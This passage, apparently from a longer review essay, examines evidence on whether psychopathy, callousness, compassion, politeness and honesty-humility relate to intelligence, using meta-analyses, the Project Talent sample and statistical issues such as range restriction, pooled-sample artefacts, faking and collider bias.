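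Even so, the affective facet may correlate with lower intelligence partly because callous people also tend to be impulsive and antisocial, and those traits go with lower intelligence too. The size of this effect depends on how strongly the facets overlap. The average correlations with verbal tests are −.18 for the affective facet and −.19 for the lifestyle facet. If the two facets correlated with each other at .5, the coefficient for callousness among people with equally impulsive lifestyles would be about −.11, so the overlap would explain only part of the relationship.

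A harder problem is that raters do not judge the facets independently. A rater who scores a prisoner's remorse has also read the criminal file, and a long list of offences probably makes the prisoner seem more callous. Inarticulate prisoners may also find it harder to express remorse convincingly, which would link low remorse scores to low verbal ability in particular. Neither problem arises in the same way with self-report questionnaires.

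### Can one subtract the criminal record?

Michels objects to treating criminality as a confound in the relationship between psychopathy and intelligence. Many psychopathy items measure criminal behaviour directly, and impulsivity and aggression are part of the concept of Factor 2. If psychopathic people score lower on intelligence tests partly because they are impulsive and break the law, then controlling for that behaviour would remove part of psychopathy itself.

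A statistical version of the objection is that removing everything callousness shares with antisocial behaviour may leave something that no longer matches the usual meaning of callousness. A callous person who never lets anyone down or breaks a rule differs from a psychopath in more than the absence of crimes. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues make a similar point about separating psychopathy from antisocial disorders, and warn that such an analysis would be hard to interpret.

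The objection is right if the question is whether people with high psychopathy scores are less intelligent. They are, by about a point, regardless of which items are responsible. But a score that includes revoked parole can't be used to tell whether intelligent people care more about others. Some researchers would also like to return psychopathy to its interpersonal and emotional core, partly because the PCL-R predicts future crime mostly through its antisocial items, and it is not very informative that past offending predicts more offending.

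A criminal record is also a poor measure of criminal behaviour, since it mostly covers crimes for which the person was caught. If intelligent offenders are better at avoiding detection, they will have shorter records and lower antisocial scores for the same conduct. The antisocial facet would then correlate negatively with intelligence even if intelligent and unintelligent people behaved equally badly. Michels's argument does not cover a correlation produced by the measurement rather than the trait.

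The simplest way to find out whether callousness goes with lower intelligence is to measure callousness separately from the other parts of psychopathy and correlate it with intelligence.

### Callousness on its own

Watts and colleagues did this with 1,257 American undergraduates, 70 percent of them women. The students filled in the short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which has a separate scale for coldheartedness, meaning a lack of empathy, remorse and affection. It also measures fearless dominance and "self-centered impulsivity", a mixture of recklessness, blaming others and exploiting them.

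The study covered three conceptions of intelligence. A conventional test measured vocabulary and abstract reasoning, and Sternberg's test measured analytical, creative and practical ability. The students rated their own emotional intelligence on a 133-item questionnaire. The correlations with the two ability tests were all small.

| Trait | Vocabulary | Abstract reasoning | Analytical | Creative | Practical |
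|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | .03 | .02 | .06 | .03 | .03 |
| Self-centered impulsivity | −.06 | −.09 | −.05 | −.12 | −.06 |
| Coldheartedness | −.06 | −.06 | −.02 | −.11 | −.07 |

Cold students scored about as low as impulsive ones, and both groups scored only slightly lower than other students. The cold students' largest deficit, on the creative test, was equivalent to 1.7 points on an IQ scale. The main dimensions of this inventory overlap little, unlike the facets of most psychopathy measures, so impulsivity probably does not explain the correlations between coldheartedness and test scores. This is the best evidence that callousness has its own negative relationship with intelligence, and that the relationship is very weak.

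Students vary less in intelligence than the general population, which can shrink a correlation. Watts and colleagues corrected for the students' range of scores on the conventional intelligence test and for their range of psychopathy scores, and neither correction changed the results significantly. But the coldheartedness scale is short, which can make it less reliable and shrink its correlations, so its true relationship with intelligence may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

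The correlations with emotional intelligence were larger and more mixed. Coldhearted students rated themselves lower on understanding and relating to other people (−.22), but slightly higher on managing stress (.13). Impulsive students rated themselves lower on every measure (−.32 to −.47). Among the men alone, the correlations between psychopathy and emotional intelligence were close to zero. These scores are self-descriptions and overlap heavily with ordinary personality traits such as extraversion, so they are little help in telling whether cold people are less able to read emotions or just less interested in doing so.

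Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues counted callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for others' feelings, as Factor 1 in young people. In samples of children under 12, Factor 1 had average correlations of .06 with verbal tests and .07 with non-verbal tests, neither distinguishable from zero. In adolescents, the averages were −.12 for verbal tests and −.14 for non-verbal tests. But the average for full IQ tests, which had twice as many adolescent samples, was .06, so it is doubtful that callousness becomes linked to lower intelligence in adolescence.

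In *Cognitive Ability and Psychopathic Traits*, Watts and colleagues also list McKenzie and Lee's (2015) study of young people's conduct problems among the few that have found a positive relationship between psychopathy and intelligence. So the evidence on children is compatible with no relationship.

Conduct disorder goes with lower intelligence, as described above, so in a sample with many children who have conduct problems, callousness could appear to be linked to lower intelligence when only the conduct problems are. Comparing callous children with and without conduct problems would help separate the two, but the review did not divide its samples this way. However, it also found slightly positive correlations between intelligence and Factor 2 in children (.08 and .09), which is one reason to doubt that misbehaviour explains everything.

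Among adults, estimates of the correlation between callousness and intelligence range from nearly zero in students to −.16 for the affective facet in the meta-analysis, and the correlation is somewhat stronger in the London sample. A correlation of −.16 means that IQ is on average 2.4 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the affective facet, with an interval from less than 1 point to 4. This estimate may overstate the link if raters mistake a criminal record or poor verbal skills for coldness, and the student estimates may understate it. A correlation between −.05 and −.15 seems most plausible.

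If the correlation between callousness and intelligence is −.16, about 0.9 percent of people two standard deviations above average in callousness have an IQ over 130, compared with 2.3 percent of the general population. If it is −.06, the share is about 1.7 percent. Very intelligent people are therefore somewhat rarer among callous people than among everyone else, but callousness still occurs at every level of intelligence in this range.

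## Agreeableness, compassion, honesty-humility and intelligence

Kindness and honesty offer a second way to test whether dark traits are related to intelligence. Compassion should go with slightly higher intelligence if callousness goes with slightly lower intelligence, and should be unrelated to intelligence if callousness is. Psychologists have also measured agreeableness in many more people than psychopathy. Agreeable people are about as intelligent as disagreeable ones. The evidence on compassion is less clear, because one very large study of American teenagers found a fairly strong positive correlation with intelligence and smaller studies did not.

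### How agreeableness and honesty-humility relate to the dark traits

All three dark triad traits are associated with low agreeableness. Agreeableness has two aspects, compassion and politeness. Compassion is concern for other people's feelings and a willingness to help them, so a lack of it is close to callousness. Politeness is respect for other people and for the rules of decent conduct, so a lack of it means being rude, pushy or ready to take advantage. A person can be high in one and low in the other, as with a gruff nurse who cares a great deal about patients.

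The Big Five model has no separate trait for honesty. Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and their colleagues studied the adjectives that seven languages use to describe personality and found six broad traits instead of five. Their HEXACO model adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. A person high in this trait does not treat others badly even when they could get away with it. The model also defines agreeableness more narrowly, as patience and forgiveness, so an agreeable person in this model puts up with some bad treatment from others.

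This distinction explains why some psychologists regard low honesty-humility as the core of the dark traits. A bad-tempered person who never cheats anyone is low in HEXACO agreeableness but not especially dark, while a swindler may be patient and forgiving but is still dishonest. Each dark triad trait also involves a lack of some part of honesty-humility, since Machiavellians are insincere, narcissists are immodest, and psychopathic people do not play fair.

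Low honesty-humility corresponds less closely to callousness. Someone can be indifferent to other people's suffering and still treat them fairly, and the HEXACO measures sympathy mostly under a different trait, emotionality. The dark factor described earlier, a rival account of the core of dark traits, explicitly includes a willingness to let others come to harm. Compassion is therefore more relevant to whether intelligent people care more about others, and honesty-humility is more relevant to whether they exploit others less.

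### The largest review

*Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) pooled correlations between 79 personality traits and 97 mental abilities from 1,325 studies, gathered over more than five years. Each study used a self-report personality questionnaire and an objective test of ability. Clinical samples and children under 12 were excluded. Almost two thirds of the correlations came from unpublished sources, so publication bias is unlikely to be a serious problem.

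Stanek and Ones also corrected each average for unreliable measurement, which weakens correlations. The standard correction is

corrected *r* = observed *r* / (√reliability of the questionnaire × √reliability of the test)

For compassion and general mental ability, the square roots of the two reliabilities average about .85 and .94, which multiply to .80. Dividing an observed correlation of .21 by .80 gives a corrected correlation of .26. Corrected correlations estimate how the traits themselves are related and are always a little further from zero than the raw ones.

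For agreeableness as a whole, the corrected average correlation with intelligence is −.01, from 375 samples with 329,621 people. The results vary more across studies than chance would produce, so Stanek and Ones also estimate the range that contains 80 percent of the true correlations in different settings, which is −.12 to .09. In most settings, a person one standard deviation above average in agreeableness has an expected IQ between 1.8 points below average and 1.4 points above.

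An average correlation of zero for agreeableness could hide opposite correlations for its parts, as happened with charm and callousness in psychopathy. Stanek and Ones therefore looked at its two aspects and narrower facets. The table gives their correlations with general mental ability, excluding the huge sample of teenagers, which needs separate treatment.

| Trait | Corrected correlation | Range for 80% of true correlations | Samples | People |
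|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (whole trait) | −.01 | −.12 to .09 | 375 | 329,621 |
| Compassion | −.01 | −.18 to .17 | 16 | 3,021 |
| Politeness | .00 | −.10 to .10 | 15 | 7,747 |
| Nurturance | .02 | −.14 to .18 | 29 | 11,264 |
| Tender-mindedness | −.05 | −.14 to .04 | 24 | 6,753 |
| Cooperation | .00 | −.05 to .05 | 22 | 9,513 |
| Lack of aggression | .00 | −.14 to .13 | 37 | 23,318 |
| Not being manipulative | −.02 | −.16 to .12 | 46 | 14,658 |
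| Modesty | −.13 | −.22 to −.03 | 21 | 18,561 |

Only modesty has a clear relationship with general mental ability, and modest people score lower. Every other average correlation is within .05 of zero, or less than one IQ point per standard deviation of the trait.

### Compassion and the Project Talent sample

In their main analysis, Stanek and Ones report a very different figure for compassion, a correlation of .26 with general mental ability across 17 samples and 357,568 people. This amounts to 3.9 IQ points per standard deviation of compassion. If two people were one standard deviation apart in compassion, the more compassionate one would have the higher IQ about 58 percent of the time. If this figure is right, people who lack compassion are, on average, noticeably less intelligent than others.

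One of the 17 samples is Project Talent, a study of American high school students that began in 1960. According to the American Institutes for Research, 987 of the 1,063 senior high schools that the organisers approached agreed to take part. About 440,000 students, roughly 5 percent of the country's high school students, spent two days on tests and questionnaires.

In an appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones repeated all their calculations without this sample. The correlation for compassion fell from .26 to −.01. Project Talent supplied 354,547 of the 357,568 people, or more than 99 percent. Larger samples count for more in the average, so the .26 is in effect Project Talent's own correlation. If all 17 samples had counted equally, the average would have been about .01.

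The same thing happens with narrower abilities:

| Ability | Correlation with compassion, all samples | People | Without Project Talent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | .26 | 357,568 | −.01 | 3,021 |
| Induction (finding rules and patterns) | .13 | 385,883 | −.05 | 25,481 |
| Memory span | .21 | 369,506 | .08 | 8,171 |
| Originality and creativity | .19 | 360,973 | .05 | 238 |

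Stanek and Ones also found that compassionate people knew more about a wide range of subjects, from spelling to business, with an average correlation of .27 across 16 kinds of knowledge. Project Talent is the only source of data for 12 of the 16.

### How Project Talent measured compassion

The students described themselves on a questionnaire with ten scales. The one closest to compassion, Social Sensitivity, measures readiness to put oneself in another person's place and includes the item "I don't like to see someone's feelings hurt". Students rated how well each statement described them, choosing one of five answers from "extremely well" to "not very well". The original scoring gave one point for either of the top two answers and none for the other three, and reversed this for negatively worded statements.

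Half a century later, Pozzebon, Damian and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the validity and reliability of the Project Talent Personality Inventory*, gave the questionnaire to 3,934 American adults along with modern ones. Its Social Sensitivity scale measured something like compassion, since it correlated at .72 with a modern scale of altruism and at .50 with one of sympathy.

But sensitivity also correlated at .53 with self-efficacy, the sense of being competent, which is not a form of kindness. It correlated at .63 with Mature Personality, a Project Talent scale about working hard and finishing what one starts, and at .65 with Culture, a scale about enjoying art and having good taste. People who described themselves as sensitive tended to describe themselves favourably in most other ways too.

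This overlap could account for much of the .26. Across all their samples, Stanek and Ones found a correlation of .32 between industriousness and general mental ability, a figure that also depends heavily on Project Talent. Suppose that Mature Personality is a fair measure of industriousness, and that compassion is related to ability only because compassionate students are also industrious. The expected correlation between compassion and ability would then be .63 × .32, or about .20. Among equally industrious students, the coefficient for compassion would fall from .26 to about .10. (This is a rough calculation, since the .63 comes from adults in 2011 and the .32 from many samples.)

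Careless answers are another possible cause. A student who answered at random would choose one of the two point-scoring options 40 percent of the time. The adults in 2011 averaged 3.89 out of 5 on Social Sensitivity, close to "quite well", so a typical attentive student probably earned points on well over 40 percent of the items. Students who didn't try, or who read too poorly to follow the statements, would therefore have scored low on both compassion and the ability tests. This would produce a positive correlation between compassion and intelligence even if the two were unrelated.

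### Which figure to believe

Stanek and Ones looked for faults in Project Talent, though they had no prior reason to distrust it. Some of its ability tests were very unreliable, but that would have weakened the correlations. They found no sign that scores had bunched at the top or bottom of the scales, and a psychologist at another university independently recalculated the results. Other studies of Americans of the same age and generation found more typical correlations, so the time and place do not explain the difference either.

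They tentatively suggest that industrious students may have tried especially hard on the tests while less industrious ones saw no point in making an effort, which would exaggerate the link between industriousness and ability. Stanek and Ones do not extend this idea to compassion, and they name order and industriousness as the traits whose results changed most. But compassion's correlation with general mental ability disappeared, and because the compassion scale overlaps so much with industriousness, it would be open to the same distortion.

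Project Talent has the advantage of representing a whole generation of high school students, whereas many personality studies recruit university students, whose narrower range of ability shrinks correlations. But this cannot plausibly explain the whole difference between Project Talent and the 16 other samples. Even if those samples had only half the normal spread of ability, a true correlation of .26 would still appear as about .13, which is above their 90 percent confidence interval of −.08 to .06.

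The figure near zero deserves more weight. Project Talent had over 350,000 participants, so chance can hardly have affected its result, but a large sample doesn't correct for a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing or students who don't take it seriously. The other samples used a variety of questionnaires and tests, so a fault in one of them matters less.

A sample of 3,021 people is rather small on its own, but Stanek and Ones have more data on narrower kinds of ability, and these don't support a positive correlation. Without Project Talent, compassion correlates at −.05 with induction and at −.07 with fluid ability in general (42 samples, 41,967 people). If anything, compassionate people do slightly worse on these tests, by about one IQ point for each standard deviation of compassion.

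The true correlation between compassion and intelligence seems most likely to be between −.05 and .10. The earlier estimate for callousness, its opposite, was between −.05 and −.15, which implies .05 to .15 for compassion, so the two ranges only partly overlap. Tender-mindedness, which is close to sympathy, fits the implied range even less well. It correlates at −.11 with induction across 62 samples, meaning that tender-minded people tend to be slightly worse at finding patterns.

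The mismatch has two likely explanations. The small deficit may occur only in people with no remorse or empathy, not in everyone who is slightly less sympathetic than average, so questionnaires given to ordinary people would mostly miss it. Or callous people may have no real deficit, and raters may be mistaking poor verbal skills or a long criminal record for coldness. The data on compassion make a strong general link between caring about others and intelligence unlikely, but they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

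### Politeness

Stanek and Ones conclude that, of the two aspects of agreeableness, compassion is positively related to ability and politeness negatively. The positive relation largely disappears without the Project Talent data. The negative relation is also weaker than their conclusion suggests, because politeness has no correlation with general mental ability.

The negative correlations are with narrower abilities and with knowledge. Polite people scored lower on induction (−.12), quantitative reasoning (−.16), mathematics knowledge (−.16) and general science knowledge (−.22). The last is equivalent to 3.3 points on an IQ scale. But the mathematics and science results come from only two samples, totaling 71,946 people. The induction and quantitative reasoning results cover barely more people (73,945 and 72,068), so the same two samples probably supply most of their data.

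Nurturance, the facet concerned with looking after others, has almost the same correlations with mathematics knowledge (−.16) and general science knowledge (−.21), again from two samples with 71,946 people. This is presumably the same finding under another name. It also conflicts with Project Talent, in which caring students knew more about nearly everything. Both results come from very large samples, so sample size alone cannot settle which is right.

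Sex differences could contribute to the negative correlations. Women usually rate themselves as more agreeable than men do. If the men in these two samples also knew more science, agreeableness would correlate negatively with science knowledge even if the two were unrelated within each sex.

Stanek and Ones explain the politeness results by treating mental energy as a limited resource. Holding back rude, manipulative or aggressive behaviour takes effort, and people who use that effort on politeness have less left for thinking and learning. Compassion also takes effort, but it creates goodwill, and others may help in return. Stanek and Ones also mention the simpler possibility that able people have less need to be polite because they can reach their goals without it.

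The first explanation is hard to test because it can account for either result, attributing a negative correlation to the energy a trait uses up and a positive one to the investment paying off. People who do not manipulate also do slightly better on induction (.08, from 132 samples and 123,436 people) and on fluid ability in general (.09), whereas they should do worse if restraining manipulative behaviour used up mental resources.

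The second explanation is that less able people compensate with good manners, rather than with manipulation as in the compensatory hypothesis. Both explanations are plausible, but they predict opposite results, so a small correlation in either direction is weak evidence for the one it fits. The zero correlation with general mental ability counts against both.

### Modesty, manipulation and honesty

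Modesty and a reluctance to manipulate people both resemble parts of honesty-humility, so the results for these two facets are indirect evidence of how honesty-humility relates to intelligence. They are only a partial substitute, since neither is a good measure of fairness or greed.

People score about 2 IQ points lower for each standard deviation increase in modesty (−.13). Modesty is the only trait in the table whose whole estimated range lies on one side of zero. Modesty questionnaires partly ask whether people think they are better than others, and someone who was always top of the class may say yes because it is true, at least of schoolwork. That person need not feel entitled to other people's money or attention, so the correlation isn't evidence that intelligent people are more selfish. The HEXACO modesty scale focuses more on entitlement, so its correlation with intelligence may well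 be weaker.

Modesty also has almost no correlation with induction (−.01, from 35 samples and 14,262 people), although induction is one of the central components of intelligence. If intelligence itself made people less modest, we would expect a negative correlation here. Modesty does correlate negatively with vocabulary (−.11), perhaps because people's opinion of themselves depends more on abilities that others notice and praise.

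Of these facets, manipulativeness is the best test of the "evil genius" idea, and it has essentially no relationship with general mental ability. Manipulative people score slightly lower on vocabulary, knowledge and step-by-step reasoning. The correlations are .11 to .13 in favour of less manipulative people, equivalent to 1.7 to 2 points on an IQ scale.

Manipulative people do better at one kind of task, producing ideas or words quickly. In five samples with 1,157 people, manipulativeness correlated at .15 with ideational fluency, the ability to come up with many ideas on a theme. In four samples with 957 people, it correlated at .17 with expressional fluency, the ability to find different ways of putting something. This fluency would help a manipulator, and may explain why some of them seem clever in conversation. But the samples are small, and the same people may appear in several of them.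 The correlation with originality is also only .06.

Together, the two facets give little reason to think that honest people are more or less intelligent than dishonest ones. Knowing someone's IQ would be almost no help in predicting whether they would exploit others.

All of these findings rely on people's descriptions of their own honesty, which can depend on the setting. Job applicants have good reason to claim to be sincere, fair and modest. If nearly all of them do, their scores bunch together near the top, which weakens any correlation with intelligence. But if more intelligent applicants are better at guessing which answers the employer wants, intelligence can appear to correlate with honesty when it actually correlates with skill at faking it. A positive correlation between intelligence and honesty-humility would therefore be less convincing among job applicants than among anonymous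 volunteers.

Selection can also narrow a sample directly, because employers reject some people at the bottom of the range. Stanek and Ones estimate that this could have happened in only 8 percent of their samples, and they expect it to have little effect on their averages. Their estimate does not address how frankly people answered, which matters more for a trait like honesty than for most others.

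## Why a correlation near zero may not mean independence

Psychopathy correlates with intelligence at about −.08, and Machiavellianism and narcissism hardly correlate with it at all. These averages could understate the true relationships. Unreliable tests and narrow samples can shrink a correlation, but correcting for them only changes −.08 to about −.13. Dishonest answers, selective samples or a curved relationship could in principle hide a strong link, though there is little sign that they do. The strongest reason for doubt is a raw dataset in which psychopathy and intelligence correlated at −.32. If that figure were right, psychopathic people would be clearly less intelligent than others on average, contrary to the stereotype.

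### Unreliable measures

Unreliable measures weaken correlations because part of every score is noise. Stanek and Ones corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the psychopathy measures had a reliability of .80 and the intelligence tests .90, the divisor would be about .85. Michels's average of −.075 would become −.088, and the IQ difference per standard deviation of psychopathy would rise from 1.1 to 1.3 points. Michels excluded studies in which either measure had a reliability below .60, so the correction would be largest if every measure had a reliability of exactly .60. The corrected correlation would then be −.125, or 1.9 IQ points.

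In Stanek and Ones (2023), *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, correction changes the average correlation between neuroticism and general mental ability from −.07 to −.08, which gives a sense of the correction's usual size.

Measurement error can weaken the observed correlation more in single studies, especially when prisoners fill in short questionnaires. In *Assessment of the Dark Triad in the Prison Population*, Suevos-Rodríguez and Burgos-Benavides found average reliabilities of .79 for Machiavellianism, .76 for narcissism and .70 for psychopathy. In the worst study, the psychopathy scale had a reliability of only .44. At that level, a true correlation of −.12 would appear as about −.08 even with a good intelligence test.

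The correction cannot change the sign of a correlation, and a correlation of zero stays at zero. It also adjusts only for noise, so it doesn't help if a test covers too little of what it is supposed to measure. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence* (Kretzschmar, Spengler and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which openness to experience correlated at .37 with verbal ability, .08 with numerical ability and .29 with a general factor based on verbal, numerical and figural tests. A researcher who had used only number problems would have found almost no correlation. Narrow tests are probably a minor problem for psychopathy, since its average correlations with verbal and non-verbal tests are both small.

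### Narrow samples

Correlations also shrink when a sample covers only part of the normal range of a trait. Among basketball professionals, for example, height predicts little about who plays well, because everyone is tall. The standard correction for this range restriction is

corrected *r* = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*² × (*u*² − 1))

where *u* is the standard deviation in the wider population divided by the standard deviation in the sample. For small correlations the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the correction just multiplies *r* by *u*. If a group of students had an IQ standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, *u* would be 1.5, and a correlation of −.075 would become −.11.

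This correction did not significantly change Watts and colleagues' results for students, but a small correlation can grow by half or more without the change being significant. The students' scores had standard deviations of 6.6 for vocabulary and 5.5 for abstract reasoning, and Watts and colleagues used 11 for a less selected group. If these figures are taken at face value, the two correlations of −.06 for coldheartedness become about −.10 and −.12. Both are still small and within the range of −.05 to −.15 that seemed most plausible for callousness.

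The students did not have an especially narrow range of psychopathy scores. Watts and colleagues compared them with 160 people from the general community and 154 offenders. The students' scores mostly varied more than the community members' did, except on coldheartedness, and less than the offenders' did.

In prisons, the correlation may therefore be stronger than in the general population, rather than weaker. If psychopathy scores vary twice as much among prisoners as in the general population, *u* is 0.5, and a correlation of −.08 in prison corresponds to only −.04 outside. Michels also notes that an unusual range of scores could have made the average correlation either too small or too large.

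The formula assumes that the same straight line describes people inside and outside the sample, and that selection happened only on the trait in question. Under these assumptions, applying both corrections in the direction that strengthens the correlation changes it from −.075 to about −.13. That is about 2 IQ points per standard deviation of psychopathy, which is still a small effect.

### The raw data that gave −.32

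Most studies publish a correlation without the individual scores behind it. Michels tried to reach the researchers behind 90 studies that used a version of the PCL with at least 100 people, and obtained seven sets of raw data. They covered 966 people, including serious juvenile offenders, women in prison and sexual offenders in civil commitment. Within the separate data sets, psychopathy and IQ mostly correlated at around −.1. When Michels combined all seven, the correlation was −.32, with a 95 percent interval from −.38 to −.26, which means IQ was 4.8 points lower for each additional standard deviation of psychopathy.

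An invented example shows how this can happen. Two samples are the same size, and in each, PCL scores have a standard deviation of 6 and IQ scores have a standard deviation of 12.

| | Average PCL score | Average IQ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 20 | 98 | −.10 |
| Sample B | 30 | 88 | −.10 |
| Both combined | 25 | 93 | −.32 |

The correlation in the combined group depends on the covariance, which is the average product of people's distances from the two overall means. Differences between people in the same sample contribute −.10 × 6 × 12, or −7.2. But people in sample B are also, on average, 5 points above the overall PCL mean and 5 points below the overall IQ mean, while people in sample A are the reverse. This contributes another −25. Dividing the total of −32.2 by the combined standard deviations, 7.8 and 13.0, gives −.32. More than three quarters of the correlation comes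 from the difference between the samples. (The combined means and standard deviations are close to those in Michels's real data.)

Michels suggests that range restriction may have made the separate correlations too small, but range restriction on psychopathy can't plausibly explain the whole gap. For a correlation of −.32 to shrink to −.1, PCL scores within each sample would need a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with 8.1 in the combined data. PCL scores in a single sample of offenders usually vary much more than that. Among the young violent offenders described earlier, the shares who reached 25 and 30 points imply a standard deviation of about 7, if the scores follow a bell curve.

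The samples probably also differed in ways unrelated to psychopathy, such as country, type of institution and choice of IQ test. Michels had to convert scores from a short version of the PCL to the 40-point scale, and scores from two other ability tests to IQs. A slight error in one conversion would shift the scores of a whole sample. In the invented example, each additional PCL point goes with 0.2 fewer IQ points within a sample, but with 1 fewer between samples. If the samples differed only in psychopathy, these two figures should be about the same.

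Kretzschmar and colleagues combined raw data from several studies, and they count the greater variety of people as an advantage of this method. It is an advantage only if the samples differ for the same reasons that individuals do.

Even so, the correlation in the whole population may differ from −.1. People in prison may be both more psychopathic and less intelligent than people at university. If so, studying prisoners and students separately and averaging the results misses part of the relationship. The London study avoided this problem because it followed boys whether or not they went to prison, and its coefficients were around −.2. But the average correlation in general-population samples was only −.06, although this category included university students.

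Michels trusts the meta-analysis more because it has over 100 studies, and seven samples whose researchers happened to reply are a poor substitute for the population. The meta-analytic average is the better guide to how people in the same kind of setting differ, but across a whole country the correlation could be two or three times as strong. Of the statistical problems, only this one could realistically change the main finding, from "almost no relationship" to "a moderate negative one".

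### Averages that cover different settings

Positive and negative correlations can average to zero. If a trait correlated with IQ at .15 in half of all settings and −.15 in the other half, the average would be zero, even though a difference of one standard deviation in the trait would correspond to a difference of more than 2 IQ points in every setting. Opposite correlations of charm and callousness with IQ can cancel out in the same way within one psychopathy scale.

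For psychopathy, we can roughly estimate how much the true correlations vary. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues report a *Q* of 604 for their 105 correlations, whereas chance alone would produce about 104. If all the studies were the same size, the true correlations would have a standard deviation of about .14 around the average of −.07. Four fifths of settings would then have a correlation between −.25 and .11, and about three in ten would have a positive one.

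The settings in which intelligence and dark traits are related are harder to identify. The clearest case involves Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of psychopathy. Its average correlation with non-verbal intelligence tests was −.24 in clinics, −.13 in prisons and similar institutions, and .03 in the general population, so a single average describes none of the three well. Individual positive results often mean very little. The strongest in the review, .47, came from a study of 13 people.

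O'Boyle and colleagues suspect that dark traits and intelligence might be strongly related in certain jobs, especially those where success depends on handling people, but they had no data to test this. The "evil genius" hypothesis could therefore be right about some group that nobody has studied properly, but not about people in general. Even the upper end of the estimated range, a correlation of .11, corresponds to only 1.7 IQ points.

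### Curved relationships

A curved relationship can have an *r* of zero. Suppose that people in the lowest third on a dark trait had an average IQ of 97, people in the middle third 106, and people in the highest third 97. The rise in IQ from the lowest third to the middle would offset the fall from the middle to the highest, even though the trait would predict a 9-point difference between the middle third and the other two.

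O'Boyle and colleagues speculate that there is a pattern of this kind, in which people with very low or very high levels of the dark traits tend to have low intelligence, while people who are moderately manipulative, self-promoting and callous tend to have above-average intelligence.

Michels tested for curved relationships in the 966 people with raw data. A straight line accounted for 10.4 percent of the variation in IQ, a curve with one bend for 11.2 percent, and a curve with two bends for 11.3 percent. With this many people, the increase from adding the first bend is probably too large to be due to chance, but Michels rightly calls it unimportant. It is about as much variation as a correlation of .09 would account for, and differences between the seven samples could have produced it.

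This test rules out a strong curve among offenders, but it isn't a good test of O'Boyle and colleagues' idea. The average PCL score was 25, and very few offenders can have scored near zero, where most people outside prison presumably would. Michels had no comparable data for Machiavellianism or narcissism, so those traits could still have a curved relationship with intelligence.

### Whether intelligent people hide dark traits better

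Questionnaires could miss intelligent psychopaths if intelligent people are better at giving harmless answers. A real positive correlation would then shrink or disappear.

Intelligence helps people fake a personality test. In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) measured this skill by asking people to answer as the ideal applicant for a particular job would, then comparing their answers with a profile based on expert ratings. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* cites earlier research as showing that successful faking requires general mental ability and knowledge. It also found that skill at looking suited to a job and skill at feigning symptoms such as depression are parts of one general ability. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* analyzed a high-stakes personality test and found weak to moderate positive correlations between estimated faking and intelligence.

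However, people who can fake well do not necessarily do so. In *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, Buehl and Melchers (2017) describe earlier research in which more intelligent people faked more, and did it better, when researchers told them to fake. Among real job applicants, the more intelligent ones faked less, perhaps because they had good chances without it. Buehl and Melchers surveyed 222 people about their interviews and put another 108 through a simulated one. They found no evidence in either study that faking helped intelligent people more.

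Concealing a strong correlation would also take an implausible amount of faking. Suppose the true correlation between a dark trait and IQ were .30, and intelligent people understated the trait just enough to reduce the observed correlation to zero. Someone with an IQ of 115 would then have to understate the trait by 0.6 standard deviations more than someone with an IQ of 85. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* cites a meta-analysis in which people told to make a good impression raised their agreeableness scores by only about 0.48 standard deviations. People with nothing to gain from an anonymous survey are unlikely to distort their answers more than people told to fake. Concealing a true correlation of .10 would take a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations, which is conceivable among job applicants.

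Raters who use the PCL check what people say against their files, so lying should be harder. If intelligent people were hiding their dark traits on questionnaires, the questionnaires would give more negative correlations with intelligence than the PCL does. But the average correlation was −.05 for other measures and −.08 for the PCL. The comparison is imperfect because intelligent offenders may fool interviewers too.

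*Assessment of Psychopathy Among Justice-Involved Adult Males With Low Versus Average Intelligence* found that PCL-R items relate to psychopathy in the same way in men with IQs below 85 and men with higher IQs. Raters therefore do not seem to interpret particular items differently depending on the offender's intelligence. But if an intelligent man lowered his ratings on every item equally, he would look less psychopathic, and this kind of analysis would not detect the distortion.

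### Selective samples

Two unrelated traits can become correlated in a group if both affect who gets into it. The table shows an invented population of 10,000 men, in which 10 percent are psychopathic, 20 percent have a low IQ, and the two are unrelated. Each trait adds 8 percentage points to a man's chance of going to prison.

| | Men | Chance of prison | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 7,200 | 2% | 144 |
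| Low IQ only | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |
| Psychopathic only | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Both | 200 | 18% | 36 |

In the population, 20 percent of psychopathic men have a low IQ, and so do 20 percent of other men. In prison, the figure is 31 percent for psychopathic men (36 of 116) and 56 percent for other men (180 of 324). A researcher who studied only prisoners would conclude that psychopathic men are more intelligent. The prison figures differ because men who end up there without psychopathy usually have some other risk factor, such as low IQ.

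Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes affect the same outcome. Its size depends on how the causes combine. If each trait instead multiplied the risk of prison by five, men with both would have a 50 percent chance of imprisonment, and 100 of them would be in prison. The share with a low IQ would be 56 percent in both groups, so the bias would disappear.

In prison samples, collider bias would make the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence too positive, so it could hide a negative relationship but not a positive, "evil genius" one. If the bias were large, the correlation should be clearly higher in prisons than in the general population. The average was −.08 in prisons and similar institutions and −.06 in the general population, so the bias does not seem to be strong.

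Collider bias might also explain why Machiavellianism had a small positive correlation with intelligence only among students, although this is speculative. People get into university through ability, hard work or both, so less able students tend to work harder. If Machiavellian people are less hard-working than others, those who get in will tend to be more able than their classmates.

### Showing that a correlation is close to zero

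A non-significant result does not establish that a correlation is zero, because a small study will often miss a real one. Equivalence testing reverses the usual procedure. The researcher first decides on the smallest correlation that would matter, say .10 in either direction, and then tests whether the data rule out anything that large. In practice, this means checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −.10 and .10. (It is 90 rather than 95 percent because the procedure combines two tests, one for each limit, and each allows a 5 percent risk of error.)

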